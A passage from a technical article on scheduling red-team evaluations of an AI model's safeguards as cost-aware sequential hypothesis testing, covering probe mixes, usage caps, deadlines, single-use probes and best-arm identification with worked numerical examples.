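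Both views are right, because the heuristic finds the right numbers and then uses them for the wrong thing. It chooses shares w_a to maximise the smallest value, over rivals j, of

Σ_a w_a D_a(i, j)/c_a.

Now take any plan with session shares s_a. The fraction of its hours that goes to type a is

h_a = s_a c_a / Σ_b s_b c_b.

Substituting this into the correct ratio gives

Σ_a s_a D_a(i, j) / Σ_b s_b c_b = Σ_a h_a D_a(i, j)/c_a.

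The right-hand side is the heuristic's formula with h_a in place of w_a. Every set of session shares corresponds to exactly one set of hour shares, so maximising one side also maximises the other. The heuristic's solution is therefore optimal if the team treats it as shares of hours. The error arises only when the team treats it as shares of sessions, as happens when a program draws the next probe type with probability w_a.

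Similarly, the average speed of a journey is the average of the speeds on each leg, weighted by the time each leg took rather than equally.

In the example, the heuristic gives 41% for type A and 59% for type B, which are the correct shares of hours. Dividing them by the session lengths gives 0.814 sessions of type A and 0.296 of type B per hour, so 73% of sessions should be type A and 27% type B. If the team instead makes 41% of its sessions type A and 59% type B, the two-hour type B sessions take up 85% of its time. Evidence against H1 then accumulates so slowly that it takes about 51 hours to reach 3.00 nats. By that point the team has 12 nats against H2, four times as much as it needs.

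The two readings agree when every probe type in the plan costs the same, or when the plan contains only one type. The mistake would therefore make no difference for H1 and H2, and a team that checked its software only on weak models might never notice it. Huang warns in a short remark that his shares are sampling frequencies, not fractions of spending.

Always running the probe type with the most evidence per hour fails under either reading. If H0 leads, type A has the highest figure of the three, at 0.40 nats per hour against H1, so a team following this rule would run type A forever and never rule out H2.

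### Why the ratio sets the limit

When errors must be rare, no method can use many fewer than ln(1/δ)/R_i hours on average. To declare H0 with a small chance of error, a team must on average have collected about ln(1/δ) nats against each rival. If it runs n_a sessions of type a on average, it collects an average of Σ_a n_a D_a(0, j) nats against rival j and spends an average of Σ_a n_a c_a hours. By definition, no combination of sessions gives more than R_0 nats per hour against every rival at once, so the team needs at least about ln(1/δ)/R_0 hours on average.

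Huang's version of this limit holds for any error limit and not only for very small ones. It replaces ln(1/δ) with

(1 − 2δ) ln[(1 − δ)/δ],

which is 2.65 nats when δ is 5%. In the example, no method that keeps the chance of error to 5% under each hypothesis can average less than 16.2 hours on a sound model.

It is harder to show that a team can get close to the limit without knowing the true hypothesis. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, prove this by separating the time when the true hypothesis leads from the time when a false one does. While the true hypothesis leads, the team follows the same plan as someone who already knew which hypothesis was true. A false hypothesis tends to lose its lead because the plan the team follows while it leads collects evidence that separates it from every other hypothesis, including the true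 one.

The probability that a false hypothesis is ahead shrinks exponentially as sessions accumulate, so the expected number of sessions run while one is ahead has an upper bound that doesn't depend on δ. As δ gets smaller, the number of sessions run while the true hypothesis is ahead grows without limit, and the rest become a negligible share of the total.

Chernoff's proof required every experiment to distinguish between every pair of hypotheses, which none of the three probe types does. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) removed this requirement by modifying his test. In the 2013 version with costs, the tester ignores the leading hypothesis at certain sessions and picks an experiment at random. The intervals between these sessions grow exponentially, so the sessions add almost nothing to the cost of a very long test.

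Forced sessions can take too much time in a short test. If the intervals between them grow by a factor of 1.5, eight of the first 20 sessions are forced. A random choice among types A, B and C takes 3.5 hours on average, so these eight sessions would use about 28 hours, more than the whole test should need. Vershinin and colleagues prove their result without forced sessions. They assume only that at least one probe type can tell each pair of hypotheses apart, which is true in the example.

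The leading hypothesis may change repeatedly in the early sessions, so a second version of the rule adds an exploration phase, an idea from Naghshvar and Javidi's *Active sequential hypothesis testing*. The team sets a fixed probability threshold above 50% and follows a separate exploration plan until some hypothesis reaches it. This plan maximises the evidence per hour for the pair of hypotheses that is hardest to separate, whichever of them is true. The team then follows the plan for the leading hypothesis, and returns to exploration if that hypothesis's probability drops below the threshold.

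In the example, the exploration plan is the same as the plan for H0, because a sound model is the hardest to confirm. Exploration would therefore take no extra hours if the model is sound. If the model is weak in conversation, the team would spend some hours on type B that it could have spent on type A.

### Simulated savings

Vershinin and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated problems. The first had 32 hypotheses and 16 actions with costs of 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 150. Each action produced a normally distributed measurement with a variance of 1 and a mean close to 2 under a randomly chosen half of the hypotheses and close to 8 under the rest. They also made two of the hypotheses distinguishable only by the most expensive action, so that no rule could avoid it altogether.

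At the strictest error limit, the cost-aware rule had an average cost of about 415 over 50,000 runs, compared with about 855 for Chernoff's original rule and about 4,700 for the bit-per-buck heuristic.

These measurements were much more informative than red-team sessions. A single one gives about 18 nats when the means are 2 and 8, whereas a session in the running example gives either nothing or between 0.2 and 1.4 nats. The main difficulty in the simulation was covering all 31 rivals, each of which needed only one or two good measurements. The running example has only two rivals, and most of the hours go on repeating noisy sessions. The simulation shows that ignoring costs can raise the total cost a lot, but its percentages don't apply to red-team sessions.

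The second problem was closer in scale, with four hypotheses and eight sensors. This time the cost of each reading was random, and the researchers tried three types of cost distribution.

| Cost distribution | Cost ignoring prices | Cost-aware cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang | not listed | not listed | 1.5–3% |
| Pareto | about 2,280 | about 500 | 78% |
| Log-logistic | about 2,450 | about 400 | 83% |

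The sensors and hypotheses were the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the costs. With Erlang costs, the sensors had fairly similar average costs, so the rule could gain little by choosing cheaper ones. With Pareto costs, the averages ranged from about 4.5 to 33, and the most expensive sensor was one of only two that could distinguish all four states. A rule that ignores costs tends to choose such a sensor, just as Chernoff's original rule tends to choose the full-day campaign.

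Red-team sessions that range from half an hour to a full day vary in cost even more than the Pareto sensors, but the example's saving for a sound model is still only 12%. Unequal costs lead to a large saving only if the expensive probe is also poor value for the decision at hand, and type C is only slightly worse value than the alternatives when the model is sound.

The exploration phase added only slightly to the cost in these simulations. Letting the tester abandon a reading that was taking too long helped with Pareto and log-logistic cost distributions but hurt with Erlang ones.

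### What the guarantee is worth at twenty sessions

Vershinin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the rule's expected cost to the cost for someone who knows the true hypothesis approaches 1 as the error limit δ approaches zero. The theorem gives no bound on how far the ratio is from 1 at any particular δ. In the example, the 18.4 hours correspond to about 15 sessions of type A and five of type B, and the δ of 5% is not very close to zero.

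A test this small can be calculated session by session. If H0 is true and the team draws every session at random from H0's plan (73% type A, 27% type B), H0 takes about 26 hours on average to get 3.00 nats ahead of both rivals, 42% longer than the formula's estimate. Some of the extra time comes from overshooting the threshold, but most comes from the random draws. By chance, H0's lead over one rival often reaches 3.00 nats well before its lead over the other, and the team then keeps spending hours on the rival it has already ruled out.

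Always running type C takes 22.1 hours by the same calculation. At a 5% error limit, mechanically following the plan that is best in theory therefore takes longer than this simple alternative. The full procedure would take a little less than 26 hours, since it concentrates on H1 or H2 whenever one of them leads.

The team can easily improve on this by stopping type A sessions once it has ruled out H1 and type B sessions once it has ruled out H2. This takes 19.5 hours on average, ignoring the small chance of stopping early with a wrong verdict. That is less time than type C takes and only 6% more than the formula gives. The method works well here because each of these two probe types helps rule out only one of H0's rivals. If the probes overlapped more, the team would have to recalculate the best mix against whichever rivals remained. In either case, the theory doesn't require the team to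 choose its next session at random.

In 1973 Chernoff acknowledged the problem with small tests, describing simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which his rule did worse than Box and Hill's at error rates of about 5%. The simulated problems were finding the odd coin in a group and matching three populations to three known averages. Box and Hill's rule approximates how much each experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty over all the hypotheses, and picks the one with the largest reduction.

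Chernoff explained that his rule gives an estimate from a few observations as much weight as one from many, so it can choose uninformative experiments early on. Unlike Chernoff's rule, Box and Hill's has no guarantee for very small error rates, except in special symmetric problems. It may still be worth using for a test of 20 sessions.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measured the gap between Chernoff's rule and the theoretical limit on realistic data. The task was to place simulated students in an achievement level, using the published statistics of 268 items from a US national science test for eighth-graders. Each item was an experiment, and the rule chose the next item based on the answers so far. For students near a boundary between levels, the rule needed 2.59 to 3.98 times as many items as the theoretical limit when the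 error limit δ was 10%, and 1.29 to 1.68 times as many when δ was 0.01%. The gap shrinks as the theory predicts, but it is still noticeable at 0.01%, which is far stricter than most red teams would set.

The largest part of this gap came from stopping late. The threshold was strict enough to guarantee the error limit for every possible student, and the actual error rate in the most confusable case was at most a fifth of that limit. Balsubramani also compared the rule with the lower limit on test length for the error rates it actually achieved. With two achievement levels, the rule needed only 8% to 15% more items than this minimum, and with three it needed 9% to 31% more, so it chose items fairly well even in short tests. A red team in the same position might save more hours by calculating or simulating the error rate of its stopping threshold than by refining its mix of probes.

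Some teams can't change probe type after every session, because switching means setting up new tools or bringing in a different expert. Kiefer and Sacks proposed a version with a single switch, which Nitinawarat and Veeravalli suggest for cases where constant switching is impractical. The team runs a first batch of varied experiments, decides which hypothesis looks true, and then runs a second batch designed to confirm it. This version has the same guarantee for very small error rates, but, as Chernoff pointed out, it doesn't specify how to choose the first batch. In a test of 20 sessions, the first batch could take up most of them.

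## Planning under usage caps and a fixed total of hours

The plans so far let a red team run any probe type as often as it likes, but in practice some types can be run only a limited number of times. If only one specialist can review scripted runs and has four free hours, the team can run type A only eight times. A developer may give outside testers only a few days with an unreleased model. Some test items also lose their value after one use, because the developer fixes the weakness they exposed or the items leak into training data. Each of these limits puts a *usage cap* on a probe type, and the release date usually limits the total hours as well.

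### Turning a cap into a price

*Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2016) works out the effect of usage caps in the simplest case. A tester has several sensors, takes one reading at a time, and wants to decide between two hypotheses with as few readings as possible. Some sensors have a cap on how often the tester may use them on average. The paper motivates the caps by battery life and fairness between sensors, but the same mathematics applies to specialists.

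The method replaces each cap with a penalty. An ordinary reading counts as 1, and a reading from capped sensor ℓ counts as 1 + λ_ℓ. The tester solves the problem using these weights instead of the caps, then adjusts λ_ℓ until the sensor's average use is within its cap. The penalty is zero if the tester would stay under the cap without it, and whenever it is positive, the best plan uses the sensor right up to its cap. To find which caps matter, the tester starts with none, solves the problem, adds any cap that the solution breaks, and repeats.

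Once the charges are set, the best choice of sensor depends only on the running total and, if there is a deadline, the number of readings left. The tester can therefore work out the whole policy beforehand and store it as a chart that divides the range between the two stopping thresholds into intervals and assigns a sensor to each.

Li and colleagues tried this with four sensors. Sensor 1 gives 0.31 nats per reading if one hypothesis is true and 0.19 if the other is, and sensor 2 gives the reverse. Sensors 3 and 4 are slightly weaker versions of the first two, with 0.27 and 0.17 nats. (These figures follow from the paper's formulas. Its table lists them against the wrong sensors.) The caps were six readings for sensor 1 and nine for sensor 2. At error limits from 6% to 10%, neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2 reached its cap, and the weaker sensors were not used. At 2% to 4%, sensor 1 reached its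 cap. At 1% and below, both did, and the weaker sensors supplied the rest of the evidence. The method needed fewer readings than an older one that picks sensors at random with fixed probabilities, and its advantage grew as the error limit became stricter.

Caps did little harm here because each capped sensor had a close substitute. A red team's probe types differ more from one another, so how much harm a cap does depends on what can replace the missing sessions.

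### Capping type A in the running example

Without caps, clearing a sound model takes about 15 type A sessions and 5.4 type B sessions, or 18.4 hours. If the team can run type A only eight times, adding this limit to the linear program gives a plan with eight type A sessions, 2.9 of type B and 1.2 of type C, which takes 19.5 hours. The full-day campaign (type C), which the uncapped plan did not use, now supplies the missing evidence against H1.

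The increase is small because type C also provides evidence against H2. If the team gives up one type A session, it loses 0.20 nats against H1. It can recover them by spending 1.40 hours on type C, about a sixth of a session. That also adds 0.20 nats against H2, so the team can drop 0.73 hours of type B. Replacing the type A session therefore takes a net 0.67 hours, which is the effective cost of type A under the cap. The session itself takes half an hour, so one more permitted session would save 0.17 hours, or about ten minutes. This saving is the cap's *shadow price*, and it would not justify much effort to find a second reviewer.

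If the model is weak in conversation (H1), the same cap adds much more time. The plan for H1 uses only type A sessions, because no other probe type in the example separates H1 from both rivals. The plan needs 9.3 sessions, and with only eight available, the expected time rises from 4.6 hours to 7.9. One more type A session would save 2.6 hours, about 15 times as much as when the model is sound. A team with few type A sessions might therefore keep some in reserve in case a type C campaign succeeds and the team has to find out which safeguards failed.

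These plans contain fractions of sessions, which make sense as long-run averages but not as a schedule. The next table shows the combinations of whole sessions that take the fewest expert hours to reach an expected 3.00 nats against both of H0's rivals.

| Cap on type A | Cheapest whole-session plan | Hours | Hours if fractions were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 15 A, 6 B | 19.5 | 18.4 |
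| 10 to 14 | 10 A, 4 B, 1 C | 21 | 18.5–19.2 |
| 4 to 9 | 4 A, 2 B, 2 C | 22 | 19.4–20.2 |
| 0 to 3 | 3 C | 24 | 20.4–20.9 |

With a cap of eight, the best plan uses only four type A sessions, so a binding cap no longer means using every session it allows. The shadow price also becomes uneven, since raising the cap from eight to nine saves nothing but raising it from nine to ten saves an hour. In a test this short, rounding matters about as much as the cap, so a team should compare whole-session plans directly instead of rounding the fractional one.

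### Average caps and hard caps

In most of the theory, a cap of eight sessions limits the average number used, whereas a specialist with four free hours needs a limit that holds in every test. Li and colleagues average over the hypotheses as well as over chance. The uncapped plans in the example use about 15 type A sessions if the model is sound, nine if it is weak in conversation and none if it is weak in agentic tasks, for an average of 8.1 if these are equally likely. Capping that average at eight would change almost nothing, and a team testing a sound model would still run about 15 type A sessions.

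Hsu and Wang (2024), in *Tradeoffs among Action Taking Policies Matter in Active Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, require the average to stay under the cap whichever hypothesis is true, as the 19.5-hour plan does. Their theory also covers limits on combinations of probe types, such as two that need the same specialist, and sources that are available only some of the time. However, all of these limits hold only on average.

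A cap on average use can allow a lot of overuse in individual runs. Suppose the team tosses a coin before testing. On heads it runs type A until it has ruled out H1 and type B until it has ruled out H2, and on tails it runs only type C. If the model is sound, a heads run uses 15.4 type A sessions on average, so the overall average is 7.7, which is within the cap. The average time is a little under 21 hours. Yet every heads run that clears the model uses at least ten type A sessions, and about 18% of heads runs use 24 or more.

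A *hard cap* limits every run. Ten clean type A sessions only just provide 3.00 nats against H1, so with a hard cap of eight, type A alone can never rule out H1. The team therefore has to run type C in every test that clears a model. The hours needed are still limited, because the team could always run only type C, which takes 22.1 hours on average if the model is sound.

### Deadlines and narrowing thresholds

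A deadline is a hard cap on the whole test that affects both what to run and when to stop. Li and colleagues found that if the tester must reach a verdict by the last reading, the two stopping thresholds move closer together as the deadline approaches and meet at the end.

The thresholds are calculated backwards from the last session. After that session, the only choice is which verdict to give. With one session left, the tester compares the expected cost of stopping with the cost of that session plus the expected cost of the verdict after it. The tester then repeats the comparison for each earlier session, back to the start.

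The first example, with a vulnerable model at 50% and a resistant one at 10%, illustrates the result. Suppose the two are equally likely at first and a wrong verdict is as bad as using 100 sessions.

| Sessions left | Declare resistant at or below | Declare vulnerable at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.42 | +1.09 |
| 1 | −1.49 | +0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the running total is +0.80 with two sessions left, testing is worth continuing, because two clean sessions would bring the total below zero and reverse the verdict. With only one session left, a clean result would lower the total only to +0.21. The verdict would be "vulnerable" whatever the result, so the last session isn't worth running.

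The same backward calculation can handle hard caps if it also tracks how many sessions of each type remain. With 20 hours and at most eight type A sessions, the running example has fewer than 18,000 possible combinations of sessions and successes, so a laptop can solve it exactly and quickly. The result would be the best policy for this test, even if error rates are not close to zero. However, the team has to assign a loss to each kind of wrong verdict and agree on starting probabilities, which Wald's thresholds don't require.

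### The smallest error for a fixed number of hours

Until now the team chose an error limit and tested for as long as it took. If the release date leaves only 20 hours, testing will often not finish. Running type A until it rules out H1 and type B until it rules out H2 takes 19.5 hours on average for a sound model, but 20 hours are enough to clear the model only 73% of the time. Thirty hours are enough 89% of the time, and 40 hours 97%.

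The alternative is to fix the hours and minimise the error. *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2019) studies a tester who has a fixed number of experiments with known outcome rates and may declare the result inconclusive at the end. One version of the problem, which fits safety testing well, minimises the chance of declaring an unsafe system safe, provided that the tester recognises a safe system with some minimum probability, such as 95%.

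Allowing an inconclusive verdict significantly changes both the best achievable error rates and the best strategy, according to *Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work. Previous fixed-length formulations required the tester to pick a hypothesis, which would force a team with weak evidence at the deadline to guess.

The main result connects the two ways of planning. For N experiments, the smallest achievable error shrinks roughly like

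e^(−N·D*),

where D* is the evidence per experiment against the hardest rival under Chernoff's plan. Kartik and colleagues count experiments, but using the cost-aware plan's 0.163 nats per hour gives the equivalent in hours: in a long test of a sound model, every 14 extra hours reduce the error about tenfold. So the same mix of probes is best for both problems in the long run. The uncertainty just moves from how long the test takes to whether it reaches a conclusion.

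In a short test, the team must also decide how willing it is to end without a conclusion. Suppose it commits to 16 type A sessions and six type B sessions, which take exactly 20 hours, and clears the model only if the number of successes is low enough.

| Successes allowed in each probe type | Sound model cleared | Model weak in conversation cleared | Model weak in agentic tasks cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
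| None | 23% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| At most one | 72% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| At most two | 94% | 9.8% | 17% |

All three rules use the same hours and sessions. The strictest rule almost never passes a weak model, but it leaves three out of four sound models without a verdict. Under the loosest rule, a model with weak agentic safeguards has about a one in six chance of passing. A company that asks for "the lowest error in 20 hours" therefore also needs to specify how often a sound model should pass.

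The team can also choose which mistake to guard against. Hsu and Wang prove that, in the limit of long tests, different kinds of error trade off against each other only if they lead to the same wrong verdict. Clearing a model that is weak in conversation and clearing one that is weak in agentic tasks are two such errors, because the chance of each depends on how the team divides its time while H0 leads. By the long-run formula, each has a probability of about 3.8% under the best 20-hour plan for H0. If the team reduces type A's share of the hours from 41% to 30%, the chance of missing an agentic weakness falls to about 2% and the chance of missing a conversational one rises to 9%. That change makes sense if an agentic failure would do far more damage.

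### Choosing adaptively within fixed hours

The long-run mix doesn't determine which probe to run at a given moment, and drawing at random wastes time in fixed-length tests too. Kartik and colleagues simulated a system with two sensors, each able to detect an anomaly only near itself, much like types A and B. The readings were very noisy, with rates of 40% and 60%. One strategy chose a sensor at random each time, while an adaptive strategy always used the sensor that could detect whichever anomaly was currently more likely. After 500 readings, the adaptive strategy's chance of wrongly declaring the system safe was about a twentieth of the random strategy's (13 decibels lower). Both strategies have the same long-run rate, so this difference doesn't appear in the theory for very long tests.

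Always targeting the likeliest rival can be inefficient, though. Chernoff proposed such a rule in 1959 and gave a counterexample. Kartik and colleagues built another by adding two experiments to their system. Each original sensor gives 0.081 nats of evidence per reading against one anomaly and none against the other. Each new experiment gives 0.078 nats against one and 0.034 against the other. Chernoff's rule always selects the original sensors because 0.081 exceeds 0.078. But the tester has to rule out both anomalies, and splitting readings equally between the new experiments gives an average of 0.056 nats per reading against each, compared with 0.041 when splitting them between the original sensors.

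The strategy that Kartik and colleagues recommend scores an experiment by its evidence against all the rivals. When the tester hopes to confirm hypothesis i, the score of experiment u is approximately

Σ_j w_j D_u(i, j), with w_j proportional to ρ(j)^s,

where ρ(j) is the current probability of rival j and s lies between 0 and 1. A likelier rival gets more weight. In longer tests s is smaller, which evens out the weights so that the tester doesn't neglect the others. One version considers only the experiments in Chernoff's mix, and in the simulation it did better than both the random strategy and Chernoff's rule. Each experiment in this theory takes up one unit of time, so a red team would have to divide the score by the length of the session, a step that the proof does not cover.

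### Probes that work only once

A scripted prompt that always gets the same answer from a model provides evidence only the first time it is used. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls this *persistent noise*, meaning that the answer may be misleading and asking again will not correct it. A team with a stock of single-use items can't reach 3.00 nats of evidence by repeating the best one, and it may use up the whole stock without getting there.

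*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) sets a more suitable goal for this case, which is to test only until the remaining tests could no longer change the decision. Finding the policy that uses the fewest hours is computationally intractable in general, so the paper uses a *greedy* rule, which picks the test that looks best now without planning ahead.

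The EC² rule starts with every complete pattern of outcomes the tests could produce. It connects any two patterns that would lead to different decisions and weights each connection by the product of the two patterns' probabilities. Each test outcome rules out some patterns and cuts the connections attached to them. The rule picks the test expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost. It allows for unequal costs and for noise that is correlated between tests.

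Greedy selection works here because of a property called *adaptive submodularity*: the expected benefit of a test, measured by this weight, can only fall as other results come in. A test that looks poor now will therefore not turn out to be essential later. Golovin and colleagues state that the expected cost of EC² is at most

2 ln(1/p) + 1

times that of the best policy, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of hypothesis and outcomes. *Adaptive Submodularity* describes the guarantee as squared-logarithmic, which is weaker.

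Even the stronger version of the guarantee is of little use for a red-team test. Suppose the 15 type A and six type B sessions of the uncapped plan were single-use items, and the three hypotheses were equally likely. The least likely combination is a sound model that fails all 21 tests, and the formula gives a factor of 121. Running all 21 tests would take only 19.5 hours, so a guarantee of using at most 121 times the hours of the best plan is worthless. EC² is useful in practice for how it ranks tests and for the failures it avoids.

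Ranking tests by how much each would reduce uncertainty about the decision can perform very badly. Golovin and colleagues construct a case with 1,024 possible answers (the size is adjustable) in which one preliminary test reveals nothing about the answer by itself, but its result is needed to interpret ten other tests. With that result, the ten tests identify the answer completely, so the best policy takes 11 tests. A greedy rule that scores tests only by their immediate reduction in uncertainty gives the preliminary test no value, so it checks the answers one at a time, which takes more than 500 tests on average.

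A red-team session spent learning how a filter responds may provide no evidence about whether the safeguards are sound, yet make every later session more productive. A rule that scores sessions one at a time would never schedule it. EC² could assign value to such a session, but only if the team had included the filter's possible behaviours in its list of patterns beforehand.

The researchers also tested their approach on a real problem, choosing questions that would show which of four economic theories best described a person's decisions. In simulations with noisy answers, three common selection rules, including one that maximised the immediate value of information, did worse than picking questions at random. A faster approximation of EC² did best when the theories' parameters were known. When the parameters were uncertain, choosing the question with the largest information gain did marginally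 better.

*Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Gan, Jia and Li, 2021) gives greedy methods for repeatable tests, with a guarantee for any error limit below one half. The guarantee does not rely on adaptive submodularity, which does not hold for this problem. The fully adaptive method picks a probe type, repeats it until the average outcome is almost certainly reliable, discards the hypotheses that don't fit, and moves on to the next type. With the hours of the running example as costs, it would run type A 21 times and then type B eight times to clear a sound model. That takes 26.5 hours, compared with 19.5 for the simpler method above.

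This approach scales to large numbers of tests. Its guarantee does not depend on how many are available, and the researchers applied the method to a cancer-detection problem with 23,135 of them, after reducing the repetition to a level that worked well in practice. A team choosing among thousands of scripted prompts has a similarly large problem, but a team with three probe types can calculate its best policy directly.

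Gan and colleagues also provide a method that fixes the order of the tests in advance and decides only when to stop. This would suit a team that has to book specialists weeks ahead. In their simulations, it needed more tests than the fully adaptive version, so it would use more expert hours.

### When the hours run out

Suppose the team planned to test until it had 3.00 nats against both rivals, H1 and H2, but the 20 hours ran out after 16 type A sessions and six type B sessions, with one success in each type. The evidence then favours H0 by 2.79 nats over H1 and 2.26 nats over H2. This result is inconclusive at the 5% error limit, but reporting only that would leave out most of what the team learned.

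Reporting the evidence against each rival hypothesis separately is more useful. The results are 16 times as probable if the model is sound as if it is weak in conversation, and 9.6 times as probable if it is sound as if it is weak in agentic tasks. By the argument behind Wald's thresholds, a model with weak agentic safeguards has at most about a 10% chance of ever producing evidence this strong that it is sound. Readers can combine these factors with their own starting odds, as long as the report also lists the elicitation rates behind them and the sessions of each type.

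The team should not lower the threshold to whatever total it reached, because that rule has no error limit. In their safety example, Kartik and colleagues treat an inconclusive result as an alarm. For a release decision, an inconclusive result therefore means that the safeguards have not passed.

The report can also include an estimate of what it would take to finish. One more clean session of each type would take 2.5 hours in total and bring both totals past 3.00. A sound model would produce both clean sessions about 85% of the time. The company can grant the extra time without weakening the error limit, because the thresholds are valid whenever the team stops.

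This flexibility is also why the result fell short. If the team had committed beforehand to 16 and six sessions, allowing one success in each, the same outcomes would have cleared the model, with at most a 3.3% chance of clearing a weak one. A sequential threshold has to be stricter because it limits error at every point where the team might stop. A team that is sure of its deadline can write down the fixed rule before the first session and use that instead. Switching to that rule after seeing the results, or extending a fixed test only when the results are disappointing, would raise the error above the figures in the table.

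## When success rates and session lengths are not known in advance

The calculations so far took every elicitation rate and session length from a table that the team filled in before testing, which few teams could do accurately. Calibrating type B alone would take 80 hours, about four times as long as the test itself, so a team may have to start with guesses or with rates from an older model. The correct values can also change during the test, as experts learn and developers patch the model. A session that an expert expects to take two hours may take five.

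### Learning the rates during the test

A team that doesn't know the elicitation rates can't say how much evidence a clean session provides. It can still find out which of several versions of a model is easiest to break, because that only requires comparing them with each other. A company might do this before choosing between three designs for its conversation filter. Statisticians call the problem *best-arm identification*, after the arms of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. Here each arm is a version of the model, and the "best" arm is the one with the highest elicitation rate.

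Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out how many sessions this takes. Their reasoning resembles Chernoff's, but the list of rivals is now infinite. The team has to rule out every set of rates under which a different version would be the weakest. If μ_a is the true rate of version a, w_a is its share of the sessions, and d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two success rates, the best achievable evidence per session is

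1/T* = max over w of { min over λ of Σ_a w_a d(μ_a, λ_a) },

where λ runs through all those rival sets of rates. The expected number of sessions is at least T* × (1 − 2δ) ln[(1 − δ)/δ].

Suppose two versions have success rates of 50% and 10%. The alternative hardest to rule out is that both have a rate of about 28%, which makes T* equal to 9.8. With an error limit of 5%, the team needs at least 26 sessions on average. If the team already knew the two rates and only had to find out which version had which, the minimum would be about five.

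In Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, the tester re-estimates each version's success rate from its results so far after every session. The tester then calculates the best shares as if those estimates were correct and runs the next session on the version furthest behind its share.

On its own, this can go badly wrong. The first two sessions on a version with a 50% rate both come back clean a quarter of the time. Its estimated rate is then zero, and the plan may give it so few further sessions that the team never collects the data to correct the estimate. Track-and-Stop therefore includes *forced exploration*. If any of the K versions has had fewer than √t − K/2 of the t sessions so far, the tester runs the version with the fewest. With three versions, each gets at least three sessions by the twentieth. If one version needs full-day campaigns, its three sessions take 24 hours.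 Garivier and Kaufmann found that the forced sessions rarely matter in practice, but without them some tests might never end.

Unknown rates also make it harder to decide when to stop. The threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann prove safe is ln[2t(K − 1)/δ], which rises with the number of sessions, t. In the example with rates of 50% and 10%, the team would need roughly 80 sessions to reach it, and the threshold would by then be about 8 nats instead of the 3.00 used earlier. A looser threshold, not yet proven safe, would reduce the number of sessions to about 45, and their simulations suggested that even this one is stricter than necessary.

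The number of sessions needed grows quickly when the versions have similar success rates. Garivier and Kaufmann simulated four options with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, at an error limit of 10%. Track-and-Stop needed about 4,000 draws on average, compared with about 9,600 for an older method that samples all remaining options equally and eliminates them one at a time. No red team can run 4,000 expert sessions, so with human testers the method can only identify a version that is much weaker than the others.

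Two versions may also be equally weak, in which case the standard rule wastes sessions trying to separate them. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) changes the stopping rule to let the tester stop after identifying any one of the tied options. This rule requires knowing how many are tied, which a red team usually won't know. A simpler solution is to decide beforehand what difference in success rates is too small to matter to the company.

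### When one version takes longer to test

Suppose one version of the model only chats and takes half an hour to test, while another uses software tools and takes a full day. In the running example, the full-day campaign dropped out of the cost-aware plans because shorter sessions could replace it. Here they can't, because no amount of testing on the chat version shows how easily the tool-using version breaks.

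Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, found the best way to divide hours between the two versions. If the versions' outcomes are about equally variable, the uncertainty in the difference between their rates is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sessions. If a session takes c₁ hours for one version and c₂ for the other, the team reaches a given precision in the fewest total hours, c₁n₁ + c₂n₂, by making the number of sessions for each version proportional to 1/√c. Under this *square-root rule*, the hours spent on each version are proportional to √c.

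With sessions of 0.5 and 8 hours, the square roots are in the ratio 1 to 4. The team should run four chat sessions for every full-day session, and spend one hour on the chat version for every four on the other. The total hours are then proportional to

(√0.5 + √8)² = 12.5,

compared with 2 × (0.5 + 8) = 17 for equal numbers of sessions, a saving of 26%. Splitting the *hours* equally also gives 17. It goes too far in the other direction, with 16 chat sessions for every full-day one.

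The square-root rule saves a worthwhile number of hours, but a team may still not have enough. If the true rates are 30% and 60% and the error limit is 5%, the rule needs roughly 190 hours and equal sessions need about 255. A team with 20 hours can't answer this question under either plan.

Kanarios and colleagues turned the rule into a simple procedure called Chernoff Overlap. The tester gives the next session to the version with the smallest n√c, and drops a version once the results show clearly enough that it isn't the best. The procedure uses the average session length observed so far, so the tester doesn't need to know the lengths in advance. They proved it optimal only for two options with normally distributed outcomes. In simulations with three options, it performed about as well as a cost-aware form of Track-and-Stop, and sometimes better. It took 85 seconds of computing time, compared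 with 1,712 for Track-and-Stop.

### Why no policy is best for every fixed budget

When the rates are known, the same long-run mix of probes is best whether the team fixes the error limit or the number of hours. When the rates are unknown, the two problems are very different. With a fixed error limit, Track-and-Stop comes close to the minimum number of sessions for every possible set of rates, if the limit is strict enough. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves that no method does the same for a fixed budget, even with only two options and yes-or-no outcomes. Any method that is as good as possible for some rates must be worse than necessary for others.

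The difficulty is that the team has to learn the rates during the test. Suppose it uses the first tenth of its sessions to estimate them and divides the rest according to the estimates. The chance that the estimates are badly wrong shrinks exponentially, but only with the length of that first tenth. If the team knew the rates from the start, its chance of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially with the length of the whole test. In a long test, misleading early results therefore become the main source of error. A team with an error limit can recover from them by testing for longer, but a team with a fixed budget can't extend the test.

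Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, extended the result to three or more options and calculated a minimum size for the loss. The comparison is with a tester who knows the rates, and so knows the best fixed shares in advance. For any method, there is some set of rates for which it needs at least

1 + ln(K)/8

times as many sessions to reach the same error in a long test. That is 14% more for three versions of a model and 29% more for ten.

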